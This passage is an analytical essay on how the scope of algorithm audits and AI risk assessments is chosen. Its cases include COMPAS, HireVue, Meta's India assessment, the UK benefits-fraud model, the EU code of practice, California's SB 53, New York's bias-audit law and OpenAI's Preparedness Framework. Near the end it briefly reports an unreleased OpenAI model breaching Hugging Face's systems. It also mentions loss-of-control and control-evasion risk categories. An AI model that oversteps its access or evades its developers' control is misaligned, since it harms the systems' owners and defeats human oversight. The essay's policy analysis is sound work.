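Geiger and colleagues examine four attempts to audit high-stakes systems. In Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that label faces as male or female, and found that all were less accurate on darker-skinned women. Microsoft and IBM accepted the results and promised improvements. Two years later, a follow-up audit found no significant differences in the systems tested before. The audit worked by its own standard, but it covered only the programs' accuracy, and many critics were worried about police using facial recognition at all. A more accurate program could make surveillance of minority neighbourhoods more effective.

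The program COMPAS gives American judges a score for how likely a defendant is to face new charges if released. The news organisation ProPublica followed up defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that COMPAS had wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as comparable white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong measure, because a given score meant the same likelihood of rearrest regardless of race.

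Both sides can be right. Suppose police rearrest 50 out of 100 people in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. A program labels 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and 70 percent of those labels prove correct in each group. It has wrongly labelled 30 percent of the people in the first group who were never rearrested (15 of 50), but only 7.5 percent of those in the second (6 of 80). ProPublica also raised objections that no error rate could settle. COMPAS counted new charges rather than convictions, so it might partly have been predicting whom the police would arrest, and it included questions about defendants' childhoods.

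Pymetrics, which screens job candidates with psychological games, hired the computer scientist Christo Wilson and his team to audit its system. In the *pymetrics audit result whitepaper* the auditors say they focused on the company's claim to comply with its own interpretation of the EEOC's guidelines. The terms were unusually open, as the auditors inspected the source code and were free to publish their contract and budget. The system passed. But the auditors did not examine whether the games are a sensible way to choose employees, and they did not test combined groups such as Black women. They argued that the relevant regulators don't recognise such groups and that testing them could lead the company to choose a less accurate model. Geiger and colleagues object that New York City, San Francisco and Canada do prohibit discrimination against combined groups. Pymetrics' chief executive, Frida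 Polli, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that adjusting a model for combined groups might itself break American discrimination law.

ShotSpotter sells police a network of microphones that listens for gunshots. The company offered the American Civil Liberties Union a confidential look at its source code without any data, and the ACLU declined. Because outsiders cannot practically test the system with live gunfire, the MacArthur Justice Center, a legal advocacy group, used police records. It found that 86 percent of responses to alerts over 21 months ended with no reported crime. According to a report ShotSpotter commissioned in reply, such records are incomplete because a gun may have been fired even if officers filed no report. This dispute over accuracy does not address residents' objection to having the microphones mainly in poor and minority neighbourhoods.

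Geiger and colleagues conclude that the scope of an audit is "contestable, negotiable, and political". They borrow the philosopher Bruno Latour's distinction between matters of fact, which evidence can settle, and matters of concern, where people also disagree about what the question is. An auditor who reduces a dispute about policing to a dispute about error rates treats the role of the police as already agreed. In their view, auditors should help the public keep arguing about the institution as well as the algorithm.

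The four cases support the claim that scope is open to dispute, but the researchers chose audits that had all drawn wide public attention, so the cases can't show how often such disputes happen. The researchers also judge success generously. They credit the ShotSpotter efforts with building public accountability even though the company blocked a full audit, and by that standard it is hard for a well-publicised audit to fail. An applicant rejected by a biased tool may prefer a narrow audit that gets the tool fixed.

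### What auditors usually examine

Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 438 people at 189 organisations involved in algorithm audits and interviewed ten leading figures. Their survey received 152 responses, some of them incomplete, including 56 from people who had taken part in an audit.

More than three-quarters of the auditors said they assessed a system's accuracy and fairness on sample data, but only about half said they assessed whether people harmed by the system had a way to report it. Most said they looked beyond legally protected groups, yet more than half of them chose only age, race or ethnicity, and sex when asked which protected groups they considered. Of 43 auditors asked for a link to their work, seven gave documentation and four gave results. Some said confidentiality agreements with clients kept them from sharing their work.

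Few auditors had both access and influence. Fifty-eight percent of hired auditors and half of those with no contract lacked access to data or technical details, while no internal auditors did. But hired and internal auditors often couldn't publish. Eighty percent of all auditors had recommended changes that the owner did not make.

These figures come from a small sample, mostly in the United States and Europe. The researchers looked mainly for professional auditors, so they probably missed community groups that do similar work. The auditors were also describing their own practice, which, if anything, would make the gaps look smaller than they are.

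### How a harm becomes an "impact"

Owners sometimes commission an impact assessment, a broader study of a system's effects on people. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021) argue that assessors partly construct the "impacts" they measure, because experts, companies and regulators have to agree on something measurable to stand in for the real harm. The substitute they choose may be a poor one.

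Their example is an environmental assessment of a building project. The assessors estimate the impact, which is how much pollution the project will add to a river compared with what would be there otherwise. Nobody directly measures the harms, which are illness, ruined crops and the loss of a place to swim. Connecting the impact to the harms takes a chemist who knows how the toxin travels, a doctor who knows what it does to the body, and perhaps a psychologist who knows how it affects children's learning.

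Hiring audits have the same gap between measured impact and actual harm. A ratio of pass rates measures impact, but it is the same whether a rejected applicant finds another job the next day or spends a year out of work. The choice of measure determines which harms can count, as it did with the lender's fairness metric, so Metcalf and colleagues want affected communities to help choose it.

They also argue that an assessment holds nobody accountable unless someone can demand changes because of it. American agencies can order a developer to alter a project after an environmental assessment, but a company that commissions an assessment of its effect on human rights decides which findings to act on. Defenders of human rights assessments reply that the public can punish a company with criticism or boycotts, but this works only if the company publishes enough for the public to judge.

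### HireVue and its auditor

HireVue sells software that scores job applicants on recorded video interviews and games. In April and May 2020, ORCAA audited one use of it, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers, including students. The software ranked candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability. The top candidates went on to an in-person interview, the bottom ones were rejected, and a human reviewer looked at the rest.

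ORCAA asked HireVue staff, a client, an AI fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the software might fail them, then drew up a list of remedies with the company. ORCAA wrote in its *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) that the audit was not comprehensive and did not cover custom assessments, which can predict how well a candidate would do the job. The auditors took HireVue's word on whether the company had carried out the remedies. They also did not study the software's code or training data, according to VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed*.

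In a press release, HireVue (2021) accurately quoted ORCAA as saying that its assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". But HireVue also called the audited case "representative", as did its chief data scientist, Zuloaga (2021), in *Industry leadership*. ORCAA had written that the case was "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall".

Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accused HireVue of mischaracterising the audit to get good press. Kevin Parker, HireVue's chief executive, denied it. The company told The Markup that its press release specified the scenario and that it had made the report public, although VentureBeat found that readers had to sign a legal agreement to see it. Zuloaga said that HireVue had been open to a broader audit, that ORCAA had asked for a single case to make the discussion concrete, and that the case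 overlapped substantially with what most candidates go through. O'Neil said she could not comment.

Later accounts have made the audit sound narrower than it was. Geiger and colleagues, citing Engler, write that HireVue did not allow the audit to cover facial analysis or predictions of employee performance. The custom assessments were outside the scope, but ORCAA did discuss facial analysis. It recorded a worry about candidates who cover their heads or faces, and noted that HireVue had begun phasing the feature out before the audit. ORCAA also did not write that HireVue had forbidden any topic. The two seem to have chosen the narrow scope together, for a sensible reason, and the word "representative" misled readers more than the scope did.

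### Meta's assessment in India

In 2019 civil society groups published several reports criticising how Facebook moderated posts in India. The company, now called Meta, commissioned the law firm Foley Hoag to assess the human rights risks there. Between March 2020 and June 2021 the firm interviewed 40 civil society representatives, academics and journalists, surveyed more than 2,000 people, and reviewed Facebook's policies and some of its content.

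Meta published a four-page summary of the assessment in its July 2022 human rights report. It called the assessment independent and said it was sharing the "insights and actions". The findings it listed included risks "caused by third parties", such as incitement to violence, and it praised the platforms as a valuable space for civil society. Meta also reported that people had made several allegations of bias in content moderation, and that the assessors "did not assess or reach conclusions about whether such bias existed".

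Human Rights Watch objected in *Meta and Hate Speech in India* (2022) that bias was a key allegation and that Meta hadn't explained why the human rights assessment of Facebook in India didn't examine it. The summary of the assessment also left out the recommendations of Foley Hoag, the law firm that carried it out. More than 20 rights groups had already asked for the full text in January, in a letter that the Association for Progressive Communications published as *Release of the Human Rights Impact Assessment of Facebook in India* (2022). The groups cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that Meta's human rights team had taken steps that could look like an attempt to narrow the study. The public evidence doesn't show whether Meta or Foley Hoag left out the question of bias.

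Meta said it had published a summary to reduce security risks, on the advice of human rights experts. It also cited actions such as hiring reviewers for 21 Indian languages, and told Human Rights Watch that it had no plans to publish more. The security risk may well be real, since the people interviewed could face reprisals. But Meta had published its Myanmar assessment in full and had released the recommendations for Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Cambodia. ARTICLE 19's *Meta* suggests writing such assessments from the start so that the company can safely publish them in full.

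Meta did at least disclose that the assessors had left out the question of bias. The omission matters a lot because complaints about moderation prompted the study.

### The UK's benefits-fraud model

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) audits its own machine-learning model, which flags possible fraud in requests for Universal Credit advances. Universal Credit is the main benefit for people of working age, and new claimants can ask for an advance while they wait for their first payment. Staff check the requests that the model flags.

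The department said in an annual report that the results of a fairness analysis of the model "do not present any immediate concerns", but it didn't publish the analysis, as Public Law Project's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered* noted. The group, a legal charity, later obtained an 11-page analysis from February 2024 through a freedom of information request. According to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*, the department had found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality.

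British equality law protects nine characteristics. The four that Computer Weekly names leave out sex, religion or belief, sexual orientation, pregnancy and maternity, and gender reassignment, and they cover ethnicity only as far as nationality reflects it. Big Brother Watch objects in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that the department's analyses use such characteristics as stand-ins for ethnicity and disability. Nationality is a weak stand-in because comparing results by nationality can't show whether the model treats Black and white British citizens differently.

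The department may lack reliable data on religion or sexual orientation. That explanation is less convincing for sex and pregnancy, because a request reproduced in the National Audit Office's *FOI 1637* (2024) refers to DWP fairness testing on age, gender and pregnancy. The choice of groups also affects retraining. The department says in its transparency record, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, that it retrains the model if a fairness assessment finds statistical disparities, so a disparity in a group that nobody analyses can't trigger retraining.

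The DWP replies that it has to protect public money. In an answer to Parliament titled *Universal Credit*, it refused to publish results of its trials because fraudsters could use them, and in July 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office accepted that it could withhold some details of its fraud models. After criticism from a parliamentary committee, the department promised to publish analyses of bias. In its *UC Advances model fairness assessment July 2025* (2025), the department credits the model with helping to more than halve the estimated scale of fraud in advances. It considers the model a "reasonable and proportionate" control and notes that staff handle the flagged cases alongside a control group.

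A disparity doesn't prove unlawful discrimination, since fraud rates may differ between groups. The department is also entitled to weigh disparities against savings. As with AI developers' tests, the case for keeping the model's inputs secret is much stronger than the case for withholding the list of groups tested.

### Audit-washing and the case for a narrow question

Goodman and Trehu use the term "audit-washing" for an inadequate audit that lets an owner claim credit for meeting a norm or law without doing the work. They argue that a bad audit can be worse than none because it draws attention away from the harm or even excuses it. One of their examples is a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly, during a period when courts ruled against several of its services. To prevent audit-washing, they want every audit to make clear who is conducting it, what it covers,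 why it is being done, and what method and standard it uses.

An independent auditor can criticize a company severely and still leave the problem of scope unsolved. In 2020, the auditors of Facebook's civil rights record called some of the company's decisions "significant setbacks for civil rights". But their audit covered only the United States, and Facebook did not promise to make every change they asked for.

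The main defence of narrow audits is that an auditor needs a question that evidence can answer. Raji and colleagues surveyed audits in fields such as finance, health and the environment, and found that nearly all had specific rules that helped define the scope. For example, an inspector can check whether a farm meets the federal standard for organic food, but corporate audits of environmental, social and governance performance cover so much that a certificate may mean very little. A narrow question helped the pymetrics audit because the auditors could trace one company claim through the code.

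This is a good reason to ask narrow questions, but it doesn't justify letting the owner pick one it expects to pass, or advertising the answer as something broader. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that claimed perfect accuracy across demographic groups, which can be checked, while facing legal action over a different question, how it had obtained its photographs of faces.

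A legislature can set an audit's scope instead of leaving it to the owner, though O'Neil told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that she feared the law would define audits too narrowly. New York City now requires bias audits of hiring tools. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) collected 44 reports covering 116 of these audits and note that even some of the auditors say the audits are not holistic evaluations.

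## When law decides which risks must be assessed

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of the most capable general-purpose models, such as GPT or Claude, which other firms build into many products. The Act defines systemic risk in a single sentence, and a voluntary code of practice lists the risks to assess. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they are following the Act, while those that don't must show this some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

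Independent experts appointed by the European Commission wrote three drafts and a final version of the code between October 2024 and July 2025. The first draft, published in November 2024, required every signatory to assess the risk of discrimination, but the final version lets a company set that risk aside after considering it. The drafters explained most of their changes, so outsiders can follow this scoping decision much more closely than the ones companies make for themselves.

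### The definition in the Act

Article 3(65) of the Act sets three conditions for a systemic risk. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through harm to "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". And it must be able to spread at scale from the model to the products built on it.

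Discrimination by a widely used model could easily meet the second and third conditions. The first is harder to meet, because much simpler systems also discriminate. The biased face-labelling programs in the Gender Shades audit, for example, were far less capable than today's most advanced models.

### Four versions of a list

| Version | Risks every signatory must assess | Discrimination | Privacy and sexual abuse images |
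|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six | One of the six | Privacy a possible further risk; images an open question |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Five | One of the five | "Additional risks for consideration" |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Four | Off the main list | Off the main list |
| Final code, July 2025 | Four | Companies must consider it, but assess it fully only if they find it systemic | Same as discrimination |

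The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) named six risks that signatories "will treat" as systemic: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and "large-scale discrimination". Signatories "may identify" others, such as large-scale invasions of privacy. The drafters asked readers what to do about AI-generated child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024) thought even this list focused too much on theoretical safety risks and too little on documented harms to people's rights.

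The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into "loss of human oversight" and kept discrimination among the five "selected" risks. It also listed the criteria for selecting risks. Some came from the Act, and some concerned the harm itself, such as how fast it spreads and whether anyone can reverse it. Others were practical, such as whether existing work showed that at least part of the risk could already be assessed.

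That last criterion is sensible if companies have to start testing soon, but it favours harms that researchers have already studied. A neglected harm stays off the list because nobody has a test for it, and companies then have little reason to pay for one. The drafters dropped the practical criteria from the next version, explaining that these criteria might change and might depend on each company's circumstances.

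The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) cut the main list of risks to four: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It moved discrimination to an appendix of "other types of risks for potential consideration", which already included privacy and sexual abuse images. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* described this as a move from the compulsory list to the optional one.

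Under the third draft, a signatory "shall" assess any other systemic risk that it can reasonably foresee, "provided that" the risk is specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. The duty was conditional, not strictly optional, but the company itself would judge whether the condition applied.

### Why the drafters shortened the list

In the third draft, the drafters gave two reasons for removing these risks from the list. They wanted the list to focus on risks specific to advanced capabilities, in line with their reading of Article 3(65). They also said the removed risks were serious but "better addressed" through other laws and through the parts of the AI Act that cover finished AI systems rather than the models inside them.

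The second reason is that different firms are best placed to run different tests. A firm that turns a general-purpose model into a hiring tool is a "downstream provider" under the Act. It knows which jobs the tool will fill and who will apply, and the model's developer usually doesn't. But it can't find out whether the model could help somebody make a nerve agent. If tests should go to whoever can do them best, a short list for model developers makes sense.

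It also saves effort. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register, objected that the draft still went beyond the Act and would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefit.

A third consideration, ease of compliance, is harder to defend. According to *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from 5Rights, the Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and others, supporters of the draft argued that companies could comply easily because many already used similar safety frameworks. The letter replied that Meta's and Google's frameworks leave out bias and discrimination. If the drafters did rely on existing frameworks, the companies' earlier choices about which risks to track helped determine what the law would require of them.

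### What the objectors said

In March 2025, some of the politicians who had negotiated the Act protested in a letter to Commission executive vice-president Henna Virkkunen. *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) said the agreed text was "crystal clear" that systemic risks include risks to fundamental rights. The politicians had never intended the assessment of those risks to be voluntary for companies.

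CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) relies on Recital 110, part of the explanatory preamble to the Act. The recital describes risks that international approaches have identified, including "harmful bias and discrimination with risks to individuals, communities or societies" as well as weapons and cyber-attacks. CDT adds that, under the Act, systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. For example, a biased model used in thousands of products could do far more damage than one used in a single product.

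Recital 110 supports the objectors, since it was plainly written with discrimination in mind. Article 3(65) supports the drafters on the disputed condition, that a systemic risk must be specific to advanced capabilities. It mentions fundamental rights as one of the things a systemic risk can harm, but harm to rights doesn't replace that condition. The objectors also cite Article 51, under which the Commission can designate a model because its impact is equivalent to that of the most capable ones. But that article covers which models are subject to the rules, not which risks their developers must assess.

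A recital can help to interpret an article but can't override it. The reading that best fits both texts is that discrimination is a systemic risk when it depends on advanced capabilities, and that nobody should assume in advance that it never does. This reading supports making companies look into discrimination, but it is weaker support for guaranteeing discrimination a place on the main list, whatever the negotiators remember intending.

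CDT also argues on the basis of the drafters' own criterion, citing research on dialect prejudice which found that larger language models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English, even as they get better at understanding the dialect. This is good evidence that some bias gets worse with scale. But smaller models have the prejudice too, so whether it is "specific to" advanced capabilities depends on how strictly one reads those words.

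### The gap between model and product

CDT's strongest practical objection is that the other laws don't cover everything the drafters left to them. A product can contain one of the most capable models and still fall outside the Act's high-risk categories, and the Act then requires no assessment of the product's effects on rights.

Even for a high-risk product, a provider must manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by supplying technical information. A firm that licenses a biased model may be unable to do much about the bias. Only public bodies and some private ones must separately assess the effects on fundamental rights. The EU's Digital Services Act also requires assessments of risks to rights, but only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

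The downstream firm may not know enough to test properly either. CDT notes that the third draft required developers to document their measures for detecting bias in training data, but not to share them with the firms building on the model. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Code of Practice Position Paper* makes the related complaint that developers send their risk documentation only to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models.

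The gap has since grown. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment to the Act postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The drafters had relied partly on those duties to address discrimination, so much of the protection they expected doesn't apply yet.

None of this shows that model developers should do all the testing. *Civil society's urgent warning* argues that, under the Act, developers are expected to assess systemic risks even where someone else must also assess them. Testing at both levels would cost more, but the developer could look for a bias that every product built on its model inherits, while the downstream firm checked how that bias affects actual applicants.

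### What the final code requires

The final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, sets out two ways a risk becomes subject to full assessment.

The first is automatic. Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks":

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, meaning risks from "enabling" attacks or accidents;
- loss of control, meaning people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model";
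- cyber offence, meaning risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks";
- harmful manipulation, meaning "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

The second route is a process in which the company lists risks that could come from the model and be systemic, analyses their characteristics and sources, and decides which ones are systemic. The company "will draw upon" a set of examples that includes non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and sexual abuse images. This wording is firmer than the third draft's "potential consideration". But being specific to high-impact capabilities is still one of the "essential characteristics" of a systemic risk.

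Suppose a company finds that its new model gives lower marks to job applications written in a regional dialect. It has to consider the problem because non-discrimination is among the examples. It then tests a much older model and finds the same bias. The company could reasonably conclude that the bias isn't specific to advanced capabilities and assess it no further under the code. It couldn't dismiss the risk of biological weapons for the same reason, even if the older model gave equally dangerous help, because that risk is on the fixed list.

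So the case for assessing a harm can be weaker if nearly every model causes it than if only the newest models could. This is defensible, since new dangers may arrive before anyone has prepared for them, and other laws already prohibit discrimination. But it puts the novelty of a harm ahead of how many people suffer it, which is a value judgment. The drafters stated the choice and gave their reasons, so the judgment isn't hidden under the definition used earlier.

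The companies' own decisions under the second route are less visible. Companies report on their risk assessments to the AI Office, and the code requires them to publish summaries only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. If a public summary doesn't mention discrimination, readers may be unable to tell whether the company looked for it and ruled it out or hardly looked.

### How companies and officials have used the code

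Because of this secrecy, there is little public evidence of how signatories have used the second route. The available evidence suggests a focus on the four specified risks. METR (2025) published an example safety framework for an imaginary developer, based mainly on the code. It has four primary risk categories and room for any others the developer identifies, and its stated subject is "potential catastrophic risks". Digital Watch's *EU advances GPAI framework with focus on forecasting systemic risks* describes talks on how companies should build realistic tests for harmful manipulation in chatbots and AI agents. Neither source shows what any company decided about discrimination.

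The duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until August 2, 2026. A fine can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models released before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

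The Commission could use these powers to ask why a company left a risk out. But in their statement on the final text, the code's chairs urged it to take a narrow approach and say clearly that the obligations cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and worried that hundreds of models would soon pass the Act's threshold for computing used in training.

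### California's casualty threshold

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk" and to summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a new frontier model.

The statute defines a catastrophic risk partly by numbers. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

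- the model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyber-attack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

If a model recommended the same wrong dose to patients in 60 hospitals over a year and 60 people died, the deaths would exceed the threshold but would probably count as separate incidents. Bad medical advice also isn't one of the three kinds of behaviour the definition covers. A model that unfairly rejected a million job applicants would fall outside the definition too, because nobody would be injured or lose property.

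California's cut-off is much easier to see than the EU's "significant impact". Anyone can ask why it is set at 50 people and not 20, or why the deaths have to happen in a single incident. But the statute still leaves developers to set their own thresholds for judging whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, so they decide how likely such an incident has to be before they act.

### New York City's bias audits

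New York City's Local Law 144 covers the kind of harm that the EU's drafters removed from their main list. Since July 2023, an employer in the city may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool.

The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's, as under the four-fifths rule. The city's rules require this for groups defined by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. In the earlier example of a tool that passed Black women at half the rate of white women, an audit under these rules would show the ratio of 0.5 that separate comparisons by sex and by race had hidden.

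The required audit does not cover age or disability, although federal law prohibits employment discrimination on both grounds. Auditors may also leave out a group that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a poor one has still complied with it, though other laws against discrimination apply.

Employers also have a lot of say over whether the law covers them. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. An employer that decides its recruiters treat the score as one consideration among several doesn't need an audit.

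For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing documents didn't prove that the other employers had broken the law, because an employer with nothing on its website might have no tool that the law covers. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, which would satisfy the four-fifths rule. The tools may have been fair, but employers with worse results may also have stopped using their tools or decided that the law didn't apply to them.

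The city has done little to check whether companies comply with the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city department that enforces it. The department had received two complaints in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, whereas the state's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

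### A minimum that may become the maximum

When law sets the scope of an evaluation, outsiders can argue about it before the tests begin. They get no comparable chance to comment on each draft of a company's internal test plan. The EU's drafters received 427 submissions in their first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. Protests over the third draft didn't restore discrimination to the main list of risks, but the final text gave risks to rights a firmer place in the process for identifying risks. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* quotes the human rights group's policy manager, Bruna Martins dos Santos, who welcomed the final version as "more balanced" but thought the drafters had still put private companies' interests ahead of civil society's requests.

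A law can also stop a company from dropping a subject when the results become awkward. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code's safety chapter as a minimum standard of practice. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that signatories must set their own limit on acceptable risk in advance and keep their models below it. The code therefore sets the four questions a signatory must ask, but leaves the signatory considerable freedom to decide how much evidence is enough, which is Rudner's problem.

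Companies may treat the code's list of risks as complete. In December 2024, Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* warned that the listed risks would draw resources away from others with better evidence behind them. CDT saw a similar danger in the third draft, which required outside evaluators to assess only the risks the developer had identified, not to look for ones it had missed. There is still little evidence for this effect, because nobody can observe what the same companies would have tested without the code. But a compliance team with a deadline will naturally start with the risks it is certain to be asked about.

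Regular revision would help, and the code's chairs recommended reviewing it about every two years. Anyone who wants discrimination back on the main list would probably have to show that some forms of it depend on advanced capabilities. That would require testing for the same biases across several generations of models, and the companies with the best access to those models have little reason to fund research that could add to their duties.

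## Which harms get tested

The EU and California name a few risks that developers must assess. Evaluators need their own list of other risks, and they usually start from a harm taxonomy, which sorts possible harms into categories. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the most widely used taxonomies, from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. It has six main categories, including misinformation and malicious use, and 21 subcategories, including toxic content and environmental damage.

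Few evaluators test every harm on such a list. They drop some because nobody knows how to measure them, and others because they seem too mild or existed long before AI.

### From a category to a test

A category such as "discrimination" is too vague to test directly. Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring What Matters*, set out the steps in between. Suppose a bank wants to test a model that approves loans:

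1. The evaluators choose a part of the system to examine, such as the model's decisions.
2. They choose a property of that part, such as how approvals are spread across groups of applicants.
3. They choose a measure, such as the difference between two groups' approval rates.
4. They set a criterion, such as a difference of no more than five percentage points.

If the model misses the criterion, the bank has found a hazard, a condition that could lead to harm. The result doesn't measure the harm itself, and neither does a ratio of pass rates in a hiring audit.

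Researchers have built far more measures for some ethical principles than for others. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers and matched them to 11 principles. Fairness accounted for 46 percent of the measures, and fairness, transparency, privacy and trust together for about 90 percent. The other seven, which include dignity, sustainability and responsibility, accounted for the rest.

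Of the measures, 57 percent examined the model, 43 percent examined its output, and only a quarter examined how people interact with the output, with some covering more than one of these. All the measures of dignity, solidarity and freedom were in that quarter. This may be one reason there are so few of them, since studying people costs more than running a model on a dataset. The review covers only computing research and stopped collecting papers in early 2024, so it leaves out newer tests and most work by social scientists.

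An earlier review, *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), found a similar pattern in more than 200 safety evaluations. Few of them covered images, audio or video, and most tested the model in isolation. Several social and ethical risks had no evaluations.

### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies are more selective about which harms they test for when a result can delay a release. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is unusually explicit about how the company chooses. Since April 2025, a risk has had to meet five criteria to become a tracked category.

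| Criterion | What OpenAI asks | What it tends to exclude |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can anyone describe how the capability would lead to severe harm? | Vague worries |
| Measurable | Can a test closely track the potential for that harm? | Harms that nobody can yet test for |
| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage? | Most discrimination and privacy leaks |
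| Net new | Was it impossible, at that scale or cost, with the tools of 2021? | Older harms that AI makes only slightly worse |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Would people feel the harm at once, or be unable to prevent it once it had begun? | Slow harms that somebody could still stop |

Three categories met all five of OpenAI's criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Scoring very high on one criterion doesn't make up for failing another. Nuclear weapons are a severe risk, but OpenAI took them off the tracked list, partly because nobody can fully study their development without classified information.

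OpenAI put nuclear weapons on a second list of "research categories", for which it promises to work on threat models and tests. This is a good way to address harms that stay neglected because nobody has a test for them. But the second list only covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm, so a risk that OpenAI considers too mild is on neither list.

The last criterion can exclude harms with many victims. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users, and over a year its advice leads one user in 100,000 to serious injury. That is 5,000 people, enough to count as severe. But the injuries would accumulate slowly and the company could correct the advice halfway through the year, so the risk might still fail the criterion.

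OpenAI argues that its other safety work covers less severe harms, and that a high bar ensures the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A list that included every harm would be harder to enforce. But harms below the bar don't get the framework's main protection, a commitment not to release a model until the safeguards are good enough.

### How persuasion left the list

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its Preparedness Framework until it revised the framework in April 2025. It wrote that persuasion risks did not fit the new criteria and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. It said it would handle them outside the framework by restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, applying its Model Spec (guidelines for how its models should behave), and investigating influence operations.

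OpenAI pointed to its definition of severe harm when it excluded persuasion, though it didn't go through the criteria one by one. That definition measures harm in deaths, grave injuries and dollars. If a model helped someone swing an election by deceiving voters, the damage would count only if someone could convert it into one of those units. The choice of units is therefore much of the reason persuasion was excluded.

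Fortune (2025) reported that some critics singled out this removal. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, criticized the company for a different change, no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular use). He accused OpenAI of "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

OpenAI made a value judgment when it removed persuasion from its framework, but it didn't hide the decision, which the framework's change log records and gives a reason for. The explanation is weaker on what replaced the tests, because catching influence operations already under way doesn't show, before release, whether a new model is much more persuasive than the last one.

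A related risk, "harmful manipulation", has since come back because of the law. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices match the EU's code and California's statute. The framework sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and the other three subjects that the EU's code makes compulsory.

OpenAI (2026) says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it. One unreleased OpenAI model had breached Hugging Face's systems, and another, Astra, seemed close to the framework's highest cybersecurity threshold. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had reached that threshold. The announcement still linked to the framework's April 2025 revision, so the 2025 criteria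 were apparently in force then.

### What developers report about social harms

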